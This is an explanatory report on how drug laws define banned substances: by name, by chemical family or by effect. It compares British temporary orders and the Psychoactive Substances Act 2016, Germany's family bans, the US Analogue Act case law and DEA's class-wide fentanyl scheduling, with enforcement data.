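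An order can take effect immediately, but it lapses after 40 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. It lasts no more than 12 months, during which the council can carry out a full review. Making, importing or supplying the drug carries up to 14 years in prison. Possession for personal use is not an offence, although police may seize the drug. American emergency orders have no exception for personal use, so users are criminally liable along with sellers.

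The Home Office made its first temporary order in April 2012, against the ketamine-like drug methoxetamine, and had made about seven by the end of 2016. They covered families of hallucinogens and stimulants as well as single drugs, and most of the substances later came under permanent control. Two of the orders were renewals, because 12 months had not been long enough to settle the drugs' long-term status. Like the United States, Britain could impose a temporary control within weeks, but gathering the evidence for a permanent one took longer than the temporary period allowed.

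The power fell out of use after 2016, when a separate law banned the supply of most psychoactive substances, whether listed or not.

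## Should a list name items, families or effects?

Britain's 2016 ban on supplying psychoactive substances defines them by their effect on people, so new drugs do not have to be added one by one. Legislators have four main ways to write a definition, and their choice affects what a prosecutor must prove and whether sellers can tell in advance that they are breaking the law.

An enumerated definition names one item. A generic definition covers every item that shares a described structure. An analogue definition covers unlisted items that are substantially similar to a listed one, as the US statute on drug analogues does. An effect-based definition covers anything that produces a stated effect, whatever its structure.

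Suppose a country has listed an invented stimulant, pelorane, and a seller brings out a close relative, pelorane-2, as a party drug.

| Definition | What a prosecutor must prove | When the seller can know the law | The next variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerated | That the powder is pelorane, which it isn't | Before selling, by reading the list | Lawful until the regulator adds it |
| Generic | That its structure fits the description | Before making it, with a chemist's help | Illegal if it still fits the description |
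| Analogue | That it resembles pelorane closely enough in structure and effect | For certain only at the verdict | Open to argument again |
| Effect-based | That it can affect a person's mind | Before selling, if the seller knows it intoxicates | Illegal at once, but needs its own evidence |

These rules also apply to people with no interest in party drugs. A chemist who makes pelorane-2 while looking for an asthma treatment can ignore a list that doesn't name it. Under a generic definition she needs a licence, even if the compound turns out to have no effect. An effect-based law is unlikely to affect her as long as nobody supplies the compound for people to take.

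### How Britain describes a family

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls some drugs by name and others by generic definition. A generic definition sets out a core chemical structure, the places where it may vary and what may go in each place. A forensic chemist who knows a compound's structure can check it against the definition without testing its effects. A definition that permits 20 variations at each of three places would cover 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 compounds, of which chemists might have made only a few hundred.

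Britain has used this method repeatedly against synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis and are sold under names such as Spice. It controlled a first generation in 2009 and a second in 2013. A "third generation" of substances that fell outside those controls then became widely available (UK government, *Circular 009/2019*, 2019). In November 2014, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs proposed a much broader definition to cover them (ACMD (2014)), but control did not begin until December 2016.

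Meanwhile, the council had to correct its proposal three times. ACMD's *Addendum to third generation synthetic cannabinoids* exempted zafirlukast, a licensed asthma medicine that the draft had covered by mistake. In January 2016, the council recommended exempting ten compounds by name, including the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and the blood-pressure drugs olmesartan and telmisartan (ACMD, 2016). Drug Science, a group that campaigns for evidence-based drug policy, says its chemists had warned the council that the approach was misguided because existing medicines contained the same structures.

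Exempting compounds by name works for medicines that doctors already prescribe, but it does little for the thousands of experimental compounds in a drug company's collection. Three pharmaceutical companies reported that the 2016 definition of synthetic cannabinoids had multiplied the number of controlled compounds in their collections by 8.5 to 150, according to the ACMD's *Considerations of barriers to research* (2021). Many of these compounds had no effect on the brain receptor through which synthetic cannabinoids intoxicate. The government narrowed the definition in November 2019, which cut the companies' totals by up to 91%, but the council described the number of structures still covered as "extremely large".

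Researchers also got less warning from the definition than its precise wording suggests. Only one of nine academic respondents had software that could check a compound against the law. A doctoral student working on cancer treatments did not learn that the compounds were controlled until a chemical supplier asked for a licence. The student had to change research direction and move to the sponsoring company, which had a licence.

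In 2021 the council considered whether Britain should list synthetic cannabinoids by name again, but thought this would give up protection against future variants. It also considered exempting compounds that tests had proved inactive, but judged this impractical to define in law, partly because legislators would have to specify which tests count. US law has used a similar approach since 2012, covering certain families of compounds only if they bind to the receptor and activate it. This keeps inactive compounds off the list, but DEA has to assess the substances individually.

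Sellers can still switch to compounds outside a broad family. In April 2021 the UN listed a synthetic cannabinoid that Britain's definition did not cover. Certara, which sells software for checking whether compounds are controlled, reports that the council has since recommended widening the definition further, and warns that the wider definition may again catch licensed medicines. The company profits from complicated definitions, but the corrections of 2015 and 2016 make its warning plausible.

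### Banning the effect

Ireland's Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010 made it an offence to sell an unlisted substance for human consumption if it can cause dependence, or can stimulate or depress the central nervous system enough to cause hallucinations or a "significant" change in things like mood, thinking or behaviour. Police may also order a seller to stop and ask a court to enforce the order. Most of the country's "head shops", which sold these drugs openly, closed within months. But the government had also listed a large batch of the drugs by name that May, so the closures can't be attributed to the Act alone.

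The British Act of 2016 sets a lower threshold. It covers any substance that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Prosecutors need not show that the effect is significant or harmful. That definition would cover coffee and beer, so Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the 1971 Act. It also exempted activities such as health care and approved research. An effect-based law therefore still needs a list of exemptions.

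Making, supplying or importing a covered substance carries up to seven years in prison. Possession is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) describes how prosecutors prove that a substance is psychoactive. A laboratory matches the seized sample to a reference standard, and government scientists supply in vitro test results and an expert's statement. If nobody has tested the compound, the police must commission the tests and then decide whether to go ahead. A new drug is therefore illegal on the day it appears, but cases involving it may be hard to prosecute for some time. In Scotland, where the law requires corroboration, suitable evidence packs were not ready until May 2017, a year after the Act came into force.

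Several defendants contested the definition. Some argued that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) was exempt as a medicine. In *R v Chapman* (2017) the Court of Appeal held that courts must decide this case by case, and that canisters not made for medical purposes and intended purely for recreation did not qualify. Others argued that the gas was not psychoactive within the meaning of the Act, but the same court rejected this in *R v Rochester* (2018). A third group argued that laboratory tests could not prove that synthetic cannabinoids affect people, but Crown Courts ruled against them. It took until 2018 to get a binding ruling on nitrous oxide, one of the country's best-known recreational drugs.

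### What happened after the British ban

The Home Office compared conditions before and after the Act. The ban applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Use in past year, ages 16–59, England and Wales | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Use in past year, ages 16–24, England and Wales | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Users who last got the drug from a shop | 25% | 13% |
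| Nitrous oxide use in past year, ages 16–59 | 2.3% (2013/14) | 2.4% |
| Deaths involving these drugs, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths involving these drugs, Scotland | 125 | 304 |
| New uncontrolled drugs found by UK forensic early warning | 8 | 8 |

The survey figures compare 2015/16 with 2016/17 unless the table gives another year. Each death figure covers the 12 months to the end of April. After the ban, the question about sources also included nitrous oxide, so the two shop figures aren't fully comparable.

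Open sale almost ended. Six months after the Act took effect, police forces reported that 31 head shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Of 104 British websites known to the National Crime Agency, three were still active in August 2017, although 17 had said they were moving elsewhere in the EU. This took few court cases. By the end of 2017 (March 2018 in Scotland), there had been 272 prosecutions and 183 convictions, compared with about 42,000 prosecutions under the 1971 Act in England and Wales in 2017 alone. Officials in Scotland and Northern Ireland had shut down nearly all shop sales before the ban, in Northern Ireland by using consumer protection rules.

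The fall in use among adults is probably real. The estimated number of users fell from 244,000 to 143,000, too large a drop to be sampling error, while use of other drugs held steady. But the third-generation synthetic cannabinoids came under the 1971 Act in December 2016, so the new law was not the only change that year. The survey also misses prisoners and most homeless people. Use in prisons appears to have risen, and the evidence on homeless users is mixed.

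The number of deaths in England and Wales is too small to show a trend. In Scotland most of the increase involved etizolam, a sedative linked to 100 deaths in the year before the ban and 259 in the year after, usually alongside other drugs such as heroin or methadone. Selling etizolam was illegal for almost all of that second year, so the Act alone did not keep it from users. The advisory council recommended a temporary order against it in December 2016, but the minister refused because the order would have ended the offence of possessing it in prison. Etizolam came under full control in June 2017. The episode helps explain why temporary orders fell out of use.

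In its review, the Home Office concluded that the Act had met most of its aims but had not ended the "cat and mouse" cycle of new drugs. It cautioned that its count of new drugs was small and came from a selective sample, and suggested that chemists still had other countries' laws to evade. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a group that campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, treats the review as an admission of failure because the trade had moved to street dealers. The disagreement is mostly about what to count, since the Act ended open sale but dealers took over much of the trade. The Home Office also said it could not tell whether total drug use or harm had fallen, because it didn't know how many people had switched to other drugs.

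Nitrous oxide does not fully fit either account. The courts confirmed that the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covered it, but surveys found no fall in use. In November 2023 the UK government listed it by name under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which made possession for recreational use an offence.

### Germany's families

Germany passed a narrower law in 2016, the New Psychoactive Substances Act, which bans described families of compounds, initially synthetic cannabinoids and relatives of amphetamine. Prosecutors had used medicines law against sellers until July 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that substances people take only to get intoxicated are not medicines. Under the Act, they have to show only that a compound fits a description. The Act doesn't cover a drug outside those families until the government amends it, whereas selling that drug in Britain would already be illegal.

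Germany's definition of synthetic cannabinoids is broader than Britain's, according to the ACMD, but it limits the size of some parts of the molecule, which reduces the number of compounds covered. German law also exempts recognised scientific, industrial and commercial uses without requiring a permit, and if a defendant claims to have been doing research, the prosecutor has to disprove it. The German government knew of no complaints from researchers and of no drug supplier who had tried that defence. This is a government's account of its own law, but British researchers did complain about a similar definition, so the exemption probably explains much of the difference in complaints.

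### Export entries and catch-all rules

Most entries on the US Commerce Control List, each identified by an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), describe a type of product and set technical limits, such as speed, accuracy or power. An exporter or a customs laboratory can measure a product to find out whether an entry covers it. A list of product names would be a poor way to control exports, because a manufacturer could rename a machine or bring out a new model.

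A published limit also encourages manufacturers to design products that fall just under it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced computer chips that met two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia then lawfully offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The department dropped the transfer-rate condition a year later.

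Catch-all rules control unlisted goods according to the buyer's intended use, so a pump that can be sold to a dairy without a licence may need one if it is going to a weapons plant. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items, an unlisted item needs an export licence if the authorities have told the exporter that it may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

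An official letter gives an exporter better notice than any list could. Without a letter, the case depends on what the exporter knew, which is hard to prove, and exporters can easily avoid finding out. US export rules try to prevent deliberate ignorance by counting awareness of "a high probability" as knowledge. Even so, a catch-all rule will not stop a sale to a convincing front company unless officials have intelligence about the buyer.

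### Fair notice, proof and coverage

The main objection to broad definitions is that people should be able to find out whether something is a crime before they do it. A list of names meets that standard best, but it also tells sellers which products they can safely switch to. Someone selling an unlabelled powder as a legal high has little need of chemical analysis to know that it affects the mind. An effect-based law instead creates doubt for people selling mild products, such as herbal remedies, that legislators forgot to exempt. The Home Office knew of no harm to exempt trades, but that finding would miss sellers who quietly withdrew a product because they were unsure whether it was legal.

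Critics also object that the British Act covers a substance "regardless of its potential for harm", as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of 'legal highs'?* puts it. Supporters can reply that waiting for proof of harm made the older system slow. That is a good argument for banning commercial sale early, since sellers can simply stop, but a weaker one for punishing users, who often don't know what is in the packet.

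Offences are easiest to prove when a list names compounds or families, because a prosecutor needs to show only the compound's identity or structure. An effect-based law requires evidence of what the compound does, which may partly explain why 42% of offences recorded under the British Act in England and Wales went no further. That figure also includes cases dropped in the public interest, and the Home Office said it could not tell whether convictions were hard to obtain.

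Britain uses a broad definition with lighter penalties in the 2016 Act, then moves the more harmful drugs to the 1971 Act, which has narrower definitions and heavier penalties. In 2017 the average custodial sentence was 10 months for possession with intent to supply under the 2016 Act, and 15 to 45 months, depending on the drug's class, for production and supply offences under the 1971 Act. This seems a fair trade-off, since people face the longest sentences only where the law is most specific. But as the Home Office acknowledged, the gap in penalties may give sellers a reason to keep replacing listed drugs with unlisted ones.

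## Can the law punish trade in a drug nobody has listed?

The United States can punish trade in some unlisted drugs as heavily as trade in listed ones. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, usually called the Federal Analogue Act, lets prosecutors treat these drugs as if DEA had already put them in Schedule I. Prosecutors must persuade a jury that the drug is similar enough to a listed one, and juries have reached different verdicts on the same company's products. Britain also punishes the supply of unlisted drugs, but more lightly.

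### What the Act covers

The definition, in 21 U.S.C. 802(32), has three clauses:

1. the substance has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II;
2. its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug;
3. a particular person represents or intends it to have such an effect.

Under section 813, an analogue counts as a Schedule I drug only "to the extent intended for human consumption". The same powder can therefore be lawful when a chemical supplier sells it and illegal when a shop sells it for smoking. The definition of an analogue also excludes approved medicines and drugs in authorised clinical trials.

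Sellers responded by putting disclaimers on their labels. Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Virginia. According to the Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, he often marked them "not for human consumption" but compared them to cocaine and crystal meth when talking to the store's owner. Some of his labels listed controlled substances and said that the product contained neither those drugs nor their analogues.

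Congress dealt with this tactic in 2018. Under the amended text in govinfo's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, a label cannot by itself show that a seller did not intend people to consume the product. Courts may also consider the marketing, whether the substance works for its advertised purpose, and how its price compares with that of the genuine product. For instance, the video store paid McFadden $15 a gram, which is more than real bath salts cost.

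### Must a drug pass both tests?

Congress put "or" between the second and third clauses of the definition and no linking word after the first. Prosecutors once argued that meeting any one of the three was enough. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), Judge Babcock disagreed. He required a structure similar to that of a listed drug, plus either a similar effect or a claim of one.

He pointed out that concentrated caffeine could be an analogue under the second clause alone, and that powdered sugar passed off as cocaine would be one under the third. The House of Representatives had also written "and" after the first clause in its 1986 bill, and the final Act dropped the word without explanation.

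Many courts, but not all, have adopted or assumed the same reading. A Second Circuit ruling, available on FindLaw, notes that the Fifth Circuit described the clauses as alternatives in 1990 and that the Eleventh Circuit declined to choose in 2002. In 2015 the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that both tests applied, because the government accepted this for that case. Without the structure test, the Act would be an effect-based law like Britain's, but with Schedule I penalties and no exemption for coffee.

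### The drug that divided DEA's chemists

Forbes and his co-defendants were charged with distributing AET, which the drug company Upjohn had marketed as an antidepressant in 1960 and later withdrawn because of toxic side effects. The federal government had never scheduled it, and two chemical manufacturers still sold it to the public. Prosecutors called it an analogue of two Schedule I hallucinogens, DMT and DET.

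Two DEA chemists gave conflicting testimony on whether the structures were substantially similar. A federal prosecutor had already declined to charge Forbes over AET because of this disagreement. Forbes knew this because he had obtained the DEA report during a separate state case.

Babcock dismissed the charges. He held that the definition was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET, because a person could not find out beforehand whether selling it was a crime. He added that Congress had wanted to stop people from inventing drugs to get around the schedules, and the defendants had not done that.

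The *Forbes* decision has had limited influence. It came from a single trial court, it concerned one drug, and few defendants will have a document showing that the government doubts its own case. In 1996 the Eleventh Circuit rejected a vagueness challenge that relied on *Forbes* (ruling available on Justia).

### What the seller must know

Babcock had also objected that the Act did not require a seller to know that the drug resembled a listed one. The Supreme Court changed that in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). The trial judge had told the jury to convict McFadden if he knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to those of a controlled drug and meant people to consume it. The Court unanimously held that this instruction was incomplete and sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the error had mattered.

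Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance, which the Court said they can do in two ways. They can show that he knew the drug was controlled, either by the schedules or by the Analogue Act, even if he didn't know which drug it was. This covers a courier who knows that his parcel contains some illegal drug. Or they can show that he knew the specific drug and the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act, as with a chemist who knows a compound's structure and effects but not the law. Knowing that a sale breaks some other law, such as a rule on labelling medicines, is not enough.

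Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should always suffice. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) suggested that the ruling could make convictions harder. But the Court said that juries may infer knowledge from evidence that a seller hid the business, evaded the police or knew that customs officers would seize the goods, so the extra burden is probably small in such cases.

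### A trial over "potpourri"

In a later case, Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie contested the charges at trial. They ran Zencense, a Florida company that sold "spice", plant material treated with a synthetic cannabinoid. The charges concerned sales of XLR-11, which was not yet listed, before late July 2012. Prosecutors called it an analogue of JWH-018, a cannabinoid already in Schedule I.

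Zencense labelled its packets "potpourri" and told staff to talk about aromas, not flavours. The company sold mainly to smoke shops, at about 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri, according to the Justice Department's Supreme Court filing, *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024). It also kept secret stores in case of a raid.

The chemists were less help to the jury. In the fullest account, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the defendants' lawyers Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) write that the prosecution's first expert applied his "own criteria" for similarity, and agreed that science has no standard definition and that reasonable chemists could differ. The defence called a university chemist, who said there was a consensus that XLR-11 was not substantially similar to JWH-018, and a former DEA chemist who had said the same while he worked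 there. A current DEA chemist then testified for the prosecution that XLR-11 was an analogue, but he considered different properties from the first expert.

In closing, the prosecutor told the jurors that they, not the chemists, should make the comparison. The judge instructed them that "substantially similar" had its everyday meaning. The jury convicted both men on XLR-11 but acquitted them on AM-2201, another cannabinoid that prosecutors had called an analogue.

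Each man received 20 years, the mandatory minimum for a separate charge of running a continuing criminal enterprise. At sentencing, the judge expressed "serious concerns" that someone who sells an analogue may not know it is illegal until the jury says so. The appeals court later upheld the drug convictions, reversed 11 others and ordered new sentences.

The evidence of what the two men knew can be read in more than one way. In *USA v. Galecki* (2023), the Ninth Circuit relied on the hidden stock, mislabelled shipments from China and a witness who explained why Zencense kept changing its ingredients: "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". But a seller who switches drugs before each listing may well believe that the new one is lawful. After federal agents raided the company's Nevada warehouse, Ritchie gave a DEA agent a tour of the Florida plant, with samples and laboratory reports.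 The agent had never heard of XLR-11 and, according to Felman and colleagues, told Ritchie that he seemed to be taking the steps to stay within the law. The Ninth Circuit thought the jury could treat the tour as a change of tactics, since agents had already found the warehouse.

### How appeal courts compare two molecules

Appeal courts disagree about whether a drug's effect can help prove that its structure is similar to a listed drug's. The Seventh and Eighth Circuits have allowed it. In *United States v. Makkar* (2015) the Tenth Circuit held that a trial judge was wrong to tell jurors they could draw that inference. Justice Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, reasoned that two drugs can produce similar effects without having similar structures.

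Some courts have compared only diagrams of the listed and unlisted molecules. The Second Circuit declined to adopt that as a general test in 2004, because a difference of one or two atoms can radically change a substance. It still upheld the Act's application in that case, because the diagrams looked alike and the body converted the unlisted substance into the listed one.

The Ninth Circuit asked in Galecki's case whether the two chemicals share "to a large degree or in the main" the same arrangement of atoms and bonds. It treated the requirement of a similar effect as a further limit on the Act's reach. Felman and colleagues object that the part the two molecules share is common in medicines, so the structure test, applied this way, excludes very little. That seems a fair criticism of the structure test alone, although prosecutors must still prove the effect and the seller's knowledge. Felman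 and colleagues also report that a group of independent scientists tried to write a method for assessing analogues but disbanded when they could not agree on the criteria.

### Why the next jury starts again

In each trial, the jury must decide whether the prosecution has proved beyond reasonable doubt that the drug is an analogue. A conviction in one trial cannot settle the question against a later defendant who took no part in it, because he had no chance to challenge the evidence. An acquittal does not make the drug lawful for the next seller either.

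A Texas retailer, the Gas Pipe, and its owners stood trial for selling Zencense products that contained XLR-11. The jury acquitted them of every analogue offence, according to Felman and colleagues. Jurors don't give reasons. They may have doubted the chemistry, or only that the owners knew enough. Either way, a shopkeeper could not have learned from the verdicts whether XLR-11 was legal.

In May 2013, about ten months after the raid on Zencense, DEA put XLR-11 in Schedule I, which settled the question for later sales. The criminal case over the earlier sales was still in court in October 2024, more than 12 years after the raid.

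### How often prosecutors use the Act

Analogue prosecutions are hard to count because the Act has no penalties of its own. Prosecutors charge analogue sellers under the ordinary drug trafficking statute, so a tally of convictions by statute would group them with heroin dealers.

Appeal rulings give a rough idea of which drugs are involved. Felman and colleagues cite 18 federal appeals rulings on the Act between 1989 and 2020, 12 of them before 2008. They say the early cases mostly concerned substances that Congress had mentioned when it passed the Act, or that the body converts into a listed drug. Bath salts and synthetic cannabinoids appear in the cases from the 2010s. Felman and colleagues chose these rulings to support a legal argument, and most federal defendants plead guilty and never produce an appeal ruling, so the number of rulings is a poor guide to how many people the government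 has charged. DEA's 2018 listing of fentanyl's relatives as a class has since removed much of the need for analogue trials over those drugs.

### Is the Act worth its costs?

The argument for the Act is clearest in the gaps between listings. JWH-018 entered Schedule I on 1 March 2011, after the spice trade had already moved to AM-2201. When Congress listed AM-2201 in July 2012, sellers were already moving to XLR-11, which was not listed until the following May. The schedules alone would not have covered AM-2201 for those 16 months or XLR-11 for the next 10. The Justice Department also argues that people who deliberately go close to the line take the risk of crossing it. Still, the Zencense jury acquitted both men on AM-2201, so the Act did not reliably close even the gap it was written for.

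Critics object most strongly to the lack of notice. According to Felman and colleagues, the government does not publish the substances it intends to call analogues, and a seller who asked chemistry professors about XLR-11 would probably have heard that it was lawful. Under *McFadden*, a seller who honestly didn't know what he was selling should now go free, which partly answers the objection. But the ruling doesn't help a seller who knows what the molecule is and sincerely judges it too different to count, because whether he "knew" that the structures were substantially similar depends on an opinion the jury forms later.

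The proof is also expensive. Brisson (2020) describes a "battle of the experts" in which each case is decided separately, so the government may have to pay to argue the same point repeatedly.

The likely burden on research is smaller. A chemist who makes a new compound for laboratory tests does not intend anyone to consume it, so the Act does not apply to her, whereas Britain's generic definitions can. Uncertainty about the law is more likely to deter a firm that sells an unlisted product for people to swallow, such as a herbal supplement.

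Brisson proposes banning whole classes of synthetic drugs, so that prosecutors would need to prove only that a substance belongs to the class. A more modest change would be for DEA to publish a list of the unscheduled drugs it regards as analogues. That would warn sellers, but it would not bind a jury, and sellers could use the list to choose their next product. If DEA used its emergency scheduling power as fast as the law allows, prosecutors would need the Analogue Act mainly for sales made before a scheduling order took effect.

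## Does banning a whole chemical family work?

The American ban on relatives of fentanyl seems to have discouraged sellers from inventing new ones, though by less than the most striking figure in its favour implies. Opioid deaths kept rising after the ban, largely because traffickers sold more fentanyl itself, which was already a controlled drug.

### One relative at a time

Fentanyl is a painkiller at least 50 times as potent as morphine. Doctors may prescribe it, so it is in Schedule II, one level below the strictest. In the mid-2010s, manufacturers abroad began making close chemical relatives of fentanyl that were not listed in any schedule. Traffickers mixed them into heroin or pressed them into fake prescription pills, so buyers often did not know what they were taking. US deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from 5,544 in 2014 to 20,145 in the year to January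 2017. Those totals include deaths involving fentanyl itself, and nobody knows how many involved its relatives.

DEA first listed fentanyl's chemical relatives by name. DEA (2018) counted eight emergency orders against 17 substances since 2015. The largest, published in the Federal Register (2018) on 1 February, named seven. After each order, manufacturers altered the molecule and traffickers sold the result as "noncontrolled". DEA officials told GAO that an emergency listing typically took more than a year, and that further relatives appeared in the meantime. Selling an unlisted relative could still be a crime under the Analogue Act, but prosecutors had to prove to each jury that it was similar to a listed drug.

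On 6 November 2017, DEA told HHS in a letter that it wanted to list the whole family. HHS replied 23 days later that it had no objection and knew of no approved medicine or registered trial that used any member. The order took effect on 6 February 2018.

### What the entry covers

The definition lists five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure. Some replace one part of the molecule with another of a stated type, and others attach small groups of atoms from a stated list. A compound belongs to the class if one or more of these changes would turn fentanyl into it. DEA modelled the definition on one that Britain had used since 1986. The class doesn't include relatives that already have their own entry, and DEA left out the changes that produce benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, the two inactive substances it had wrongly listed in 1985.

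DEA could not name every member, since chemists had not yet made many of them. It promised to publish names as laboratories found new members, and its *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl Related Substances* (2019) listed five. But the order covered a compound whether or not DEA had named it. Congress later put the same rule into statute with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), known as the HALT Fentanyl Act. The Attorney General may publish a list of members, but a substance's absence from it "does not negate the control status of the substance". A chemical supplier who doesn't find a compound on DEA's list therefore still has to compare its structure with the definition. That is more work than checking a list of names, but he can get an answer before he sells anything, which he could not do under the Analogue Act.

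The emergency power requires DEA to consider a drug's history of abuse, and a compound nobody has made has none. DEA reasoned that known compounds with the listed changes had effects like fentanyl's, so it could expect the rest to be dangerous too. It also argued that Congress meant the power to prevent harm, so DEA should not have to wait for each new drug to kill people. Nobody had tested most of the class, so DEA's prediction went well beyond the evidence. HHS officials told GAO that also requiring a fentanyl-like effect in the definition would have reduced the need to remove harmless members later. DEA replied that nobody would then know whether a new compound was illegal until somebody tested it.

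### Why DEA could not make the class permanent

Before DEA can permanently list a substance, HHS must evaluate it under the eight statutory factors. In 2019 DEA asked HHS to evaluate 16 individual members of the class, and in February 2020 it asked HHS to evaluate the whole class. HHS finished 11 of the 16 in July 2020 and four more in March 2021. The class has thousands of members, including compounds no one has made. At a pace of 15 in just under two years, evaluating 1,000 of them would take more than a century.

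The health department's Assistant Secretary for Health told Congress in January 2020 that evaluating the whole class might not be feasible. DEA could have tried to list the class without findings on each member, but a court might well have struck the rule down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025). Because DEA never began the procedure for permanent listing, it could not extend the emergency listing by a year.

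Congress can list substances without these findings, and it passed an extension on 6 February 2020, the day the order was due to expire. That extension ran to May 2021, and several more followed, the last to 30 September 2025. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed on 16 July 2025, put the class permanently in Schedule I from that day. It gave the Attorney General six months to issue implementing rules, but the listing did not depend on them. The Act also simplified registration for researchers who study Schedule I drugs.

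By then the class had been under temporary control for seven years and five months, more than twice the three years that the emergency power allows. DEA could use that power to list a family quickly, but it had no workable way to make a class listing of this size permanent. In practice, that required an Act of Congress.

### The penalties

Federal law sets minimum sentences for making, selling or importing fentanyl and "any analogue" of it. These rules are older than the class order, and the HALT Fentanyl Act expressly extends them to every member of the class. The minimum is five years for 10 grams of a mixture that contains a detectable amount of an analogue. It rises to ten years at 100 grams for an analogue, compared with 400 grams for fentanyl itself. If somebody dies or is seriously injured from using the drug, the minimum is 20 years and the maximum is life.

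The ten-year minimum depends on the weight of the whole mixture, so selling 100 grams of heroin with a trace of an analogue from the banned class is enough to trigger it. Defence and civil rights groups told GAO that some defendants faced these sentences without knowing the analogue was there. The knowledge rule in *McFadden* doesn't help a dealer who knows he is selling heroin. Judges can go below the minimum if the defendant helps investigators or qualifies for a statutory exception known as the safety valve.

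Prosecutors seldom used the class entry in its early years. US Attorneys' offices reported eight cases by December 2020. Four involved people acting alone, and four involved members of larger trafficking groups, including one case with 22 defendants. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports that only three people were sentenced for trafficking substances covered by the class entry in fiscal years 2019 and 2020. The number of sentences for all fentanyl analogues rose from 126 in 2019 to 348 in 2024, but that total includes analogues with their own entries, and the number for fentanyl itself quadrupled.

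Both sides can cite the low numbers. Supporters can say that the entry deterred people from making new relatives, leaving little to prosecute. Federal public defenders told GAO that the class ban was unnecessary because harmful analogues were illegal without it. At least 143 of the 194 analogue cases prosecutors recorded in fiscal year 2019 also involved a Schedule I drug, which suggests that many dealers would have faced serious charges anyway.

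### China's class control

A US listing has little direct effect on laboratories abroad. DEA named China and Mexico as main sources of fentanyl and its relatives, and the US government pressed China to list the whole family. Officials at the White House drug policy office told GAO that this had been a top priority, and that the President and the US ambassador had raised it with Chinese officials. China announced a class control on 1 April 2019, effective 1 May, and described it as a way to prevent harm from new drugs in advance. The Chinese definition describes four kinds of structural change and the US definition five, but US officials consider the Chinese one slightly broader, partly because it covers some of the ingredients for making fentanyl.

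According to the US State Department, China also stepped up screening and inspections at chemical centres and sales sites, though the number of Chinese prosecutions would be a better measure of enforcement. US border records provide some outside evidence. Customs officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its relatives arriving from China in fiscal year 2018, and ten in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020.

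Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. The monthly average from all countries rose from 66 before China acted to 92 afterward. US officials said criminal groups were importing ingredients and making fentanyl in Mexico.

Much of the fall in seizures from China came in the 16 months before the law took effect. Chinese manufacturers may have stopped early because they expected the law, but American officials had also got better at finding drugs in the mail. The customs records do not separate fentanyl from its relatives, so they cannot show whether new relatives stopped coming. They fit the view that China's pressure on its manufacturers helped end direct shipments, while traffickers found another way to supply the same market.

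### Did new relatives stop appearing?

GAO compared reports from American crime laboratories for 2016 and 2017 with those for 2018 and 2019. Reports of fentanyl relatives not listed by name fell by 89%, from 7,058 to 787. Most of that fall occurred because DEA had listed 11 relatives by name shortly before the class order, which took them out of the later count. Laboratories were still finding those 11 in large numbers.

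| Laboratory reports | 2016–17 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives without their own entry | 7,058 | 787 |
| The 11 relatives listed just before the class order | mostly counted in the row above | 5,065 |
| All fentanyl relatives and related compounds | 28,464 | 43,967 |

Adding the 11 back gives 5,852 reports for 2018 and 2019, a fall of about 17%. This comparison is rough, but closer to like-for-like than the 89%. Reports in the last row, which also includes some ingredients and relatives that DEA had listed earlier, rose by 54%.

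The number of new relatives is better evidence, because listing an old one does not change that number. DEA identified 26 new relatives between January 2016 and January 2018, and 12 between the class order and July 2020. The rate fell from about 12 a year to about five. The later ones were also rare. Laboratories reported one of the earlier relatives 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times as often as all 12 later ones combined. A class ban should have roughly this effect, because a manufacturer who alters fentanyl to escape the list gains nothing if the altered version is already on it.

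Before-and-after counts cannot show how many new relatives would have appeared without the ban because, as with Britain's 2016 ban, there is no comparison group. DEA officials credited the individual listings and China's control as well as the class order, and named prices, drug screening and police priorities as other possible influences. Laboratories also analyse only about 70% of the drug samples that police submit. GAO would not say what had caused the decline.

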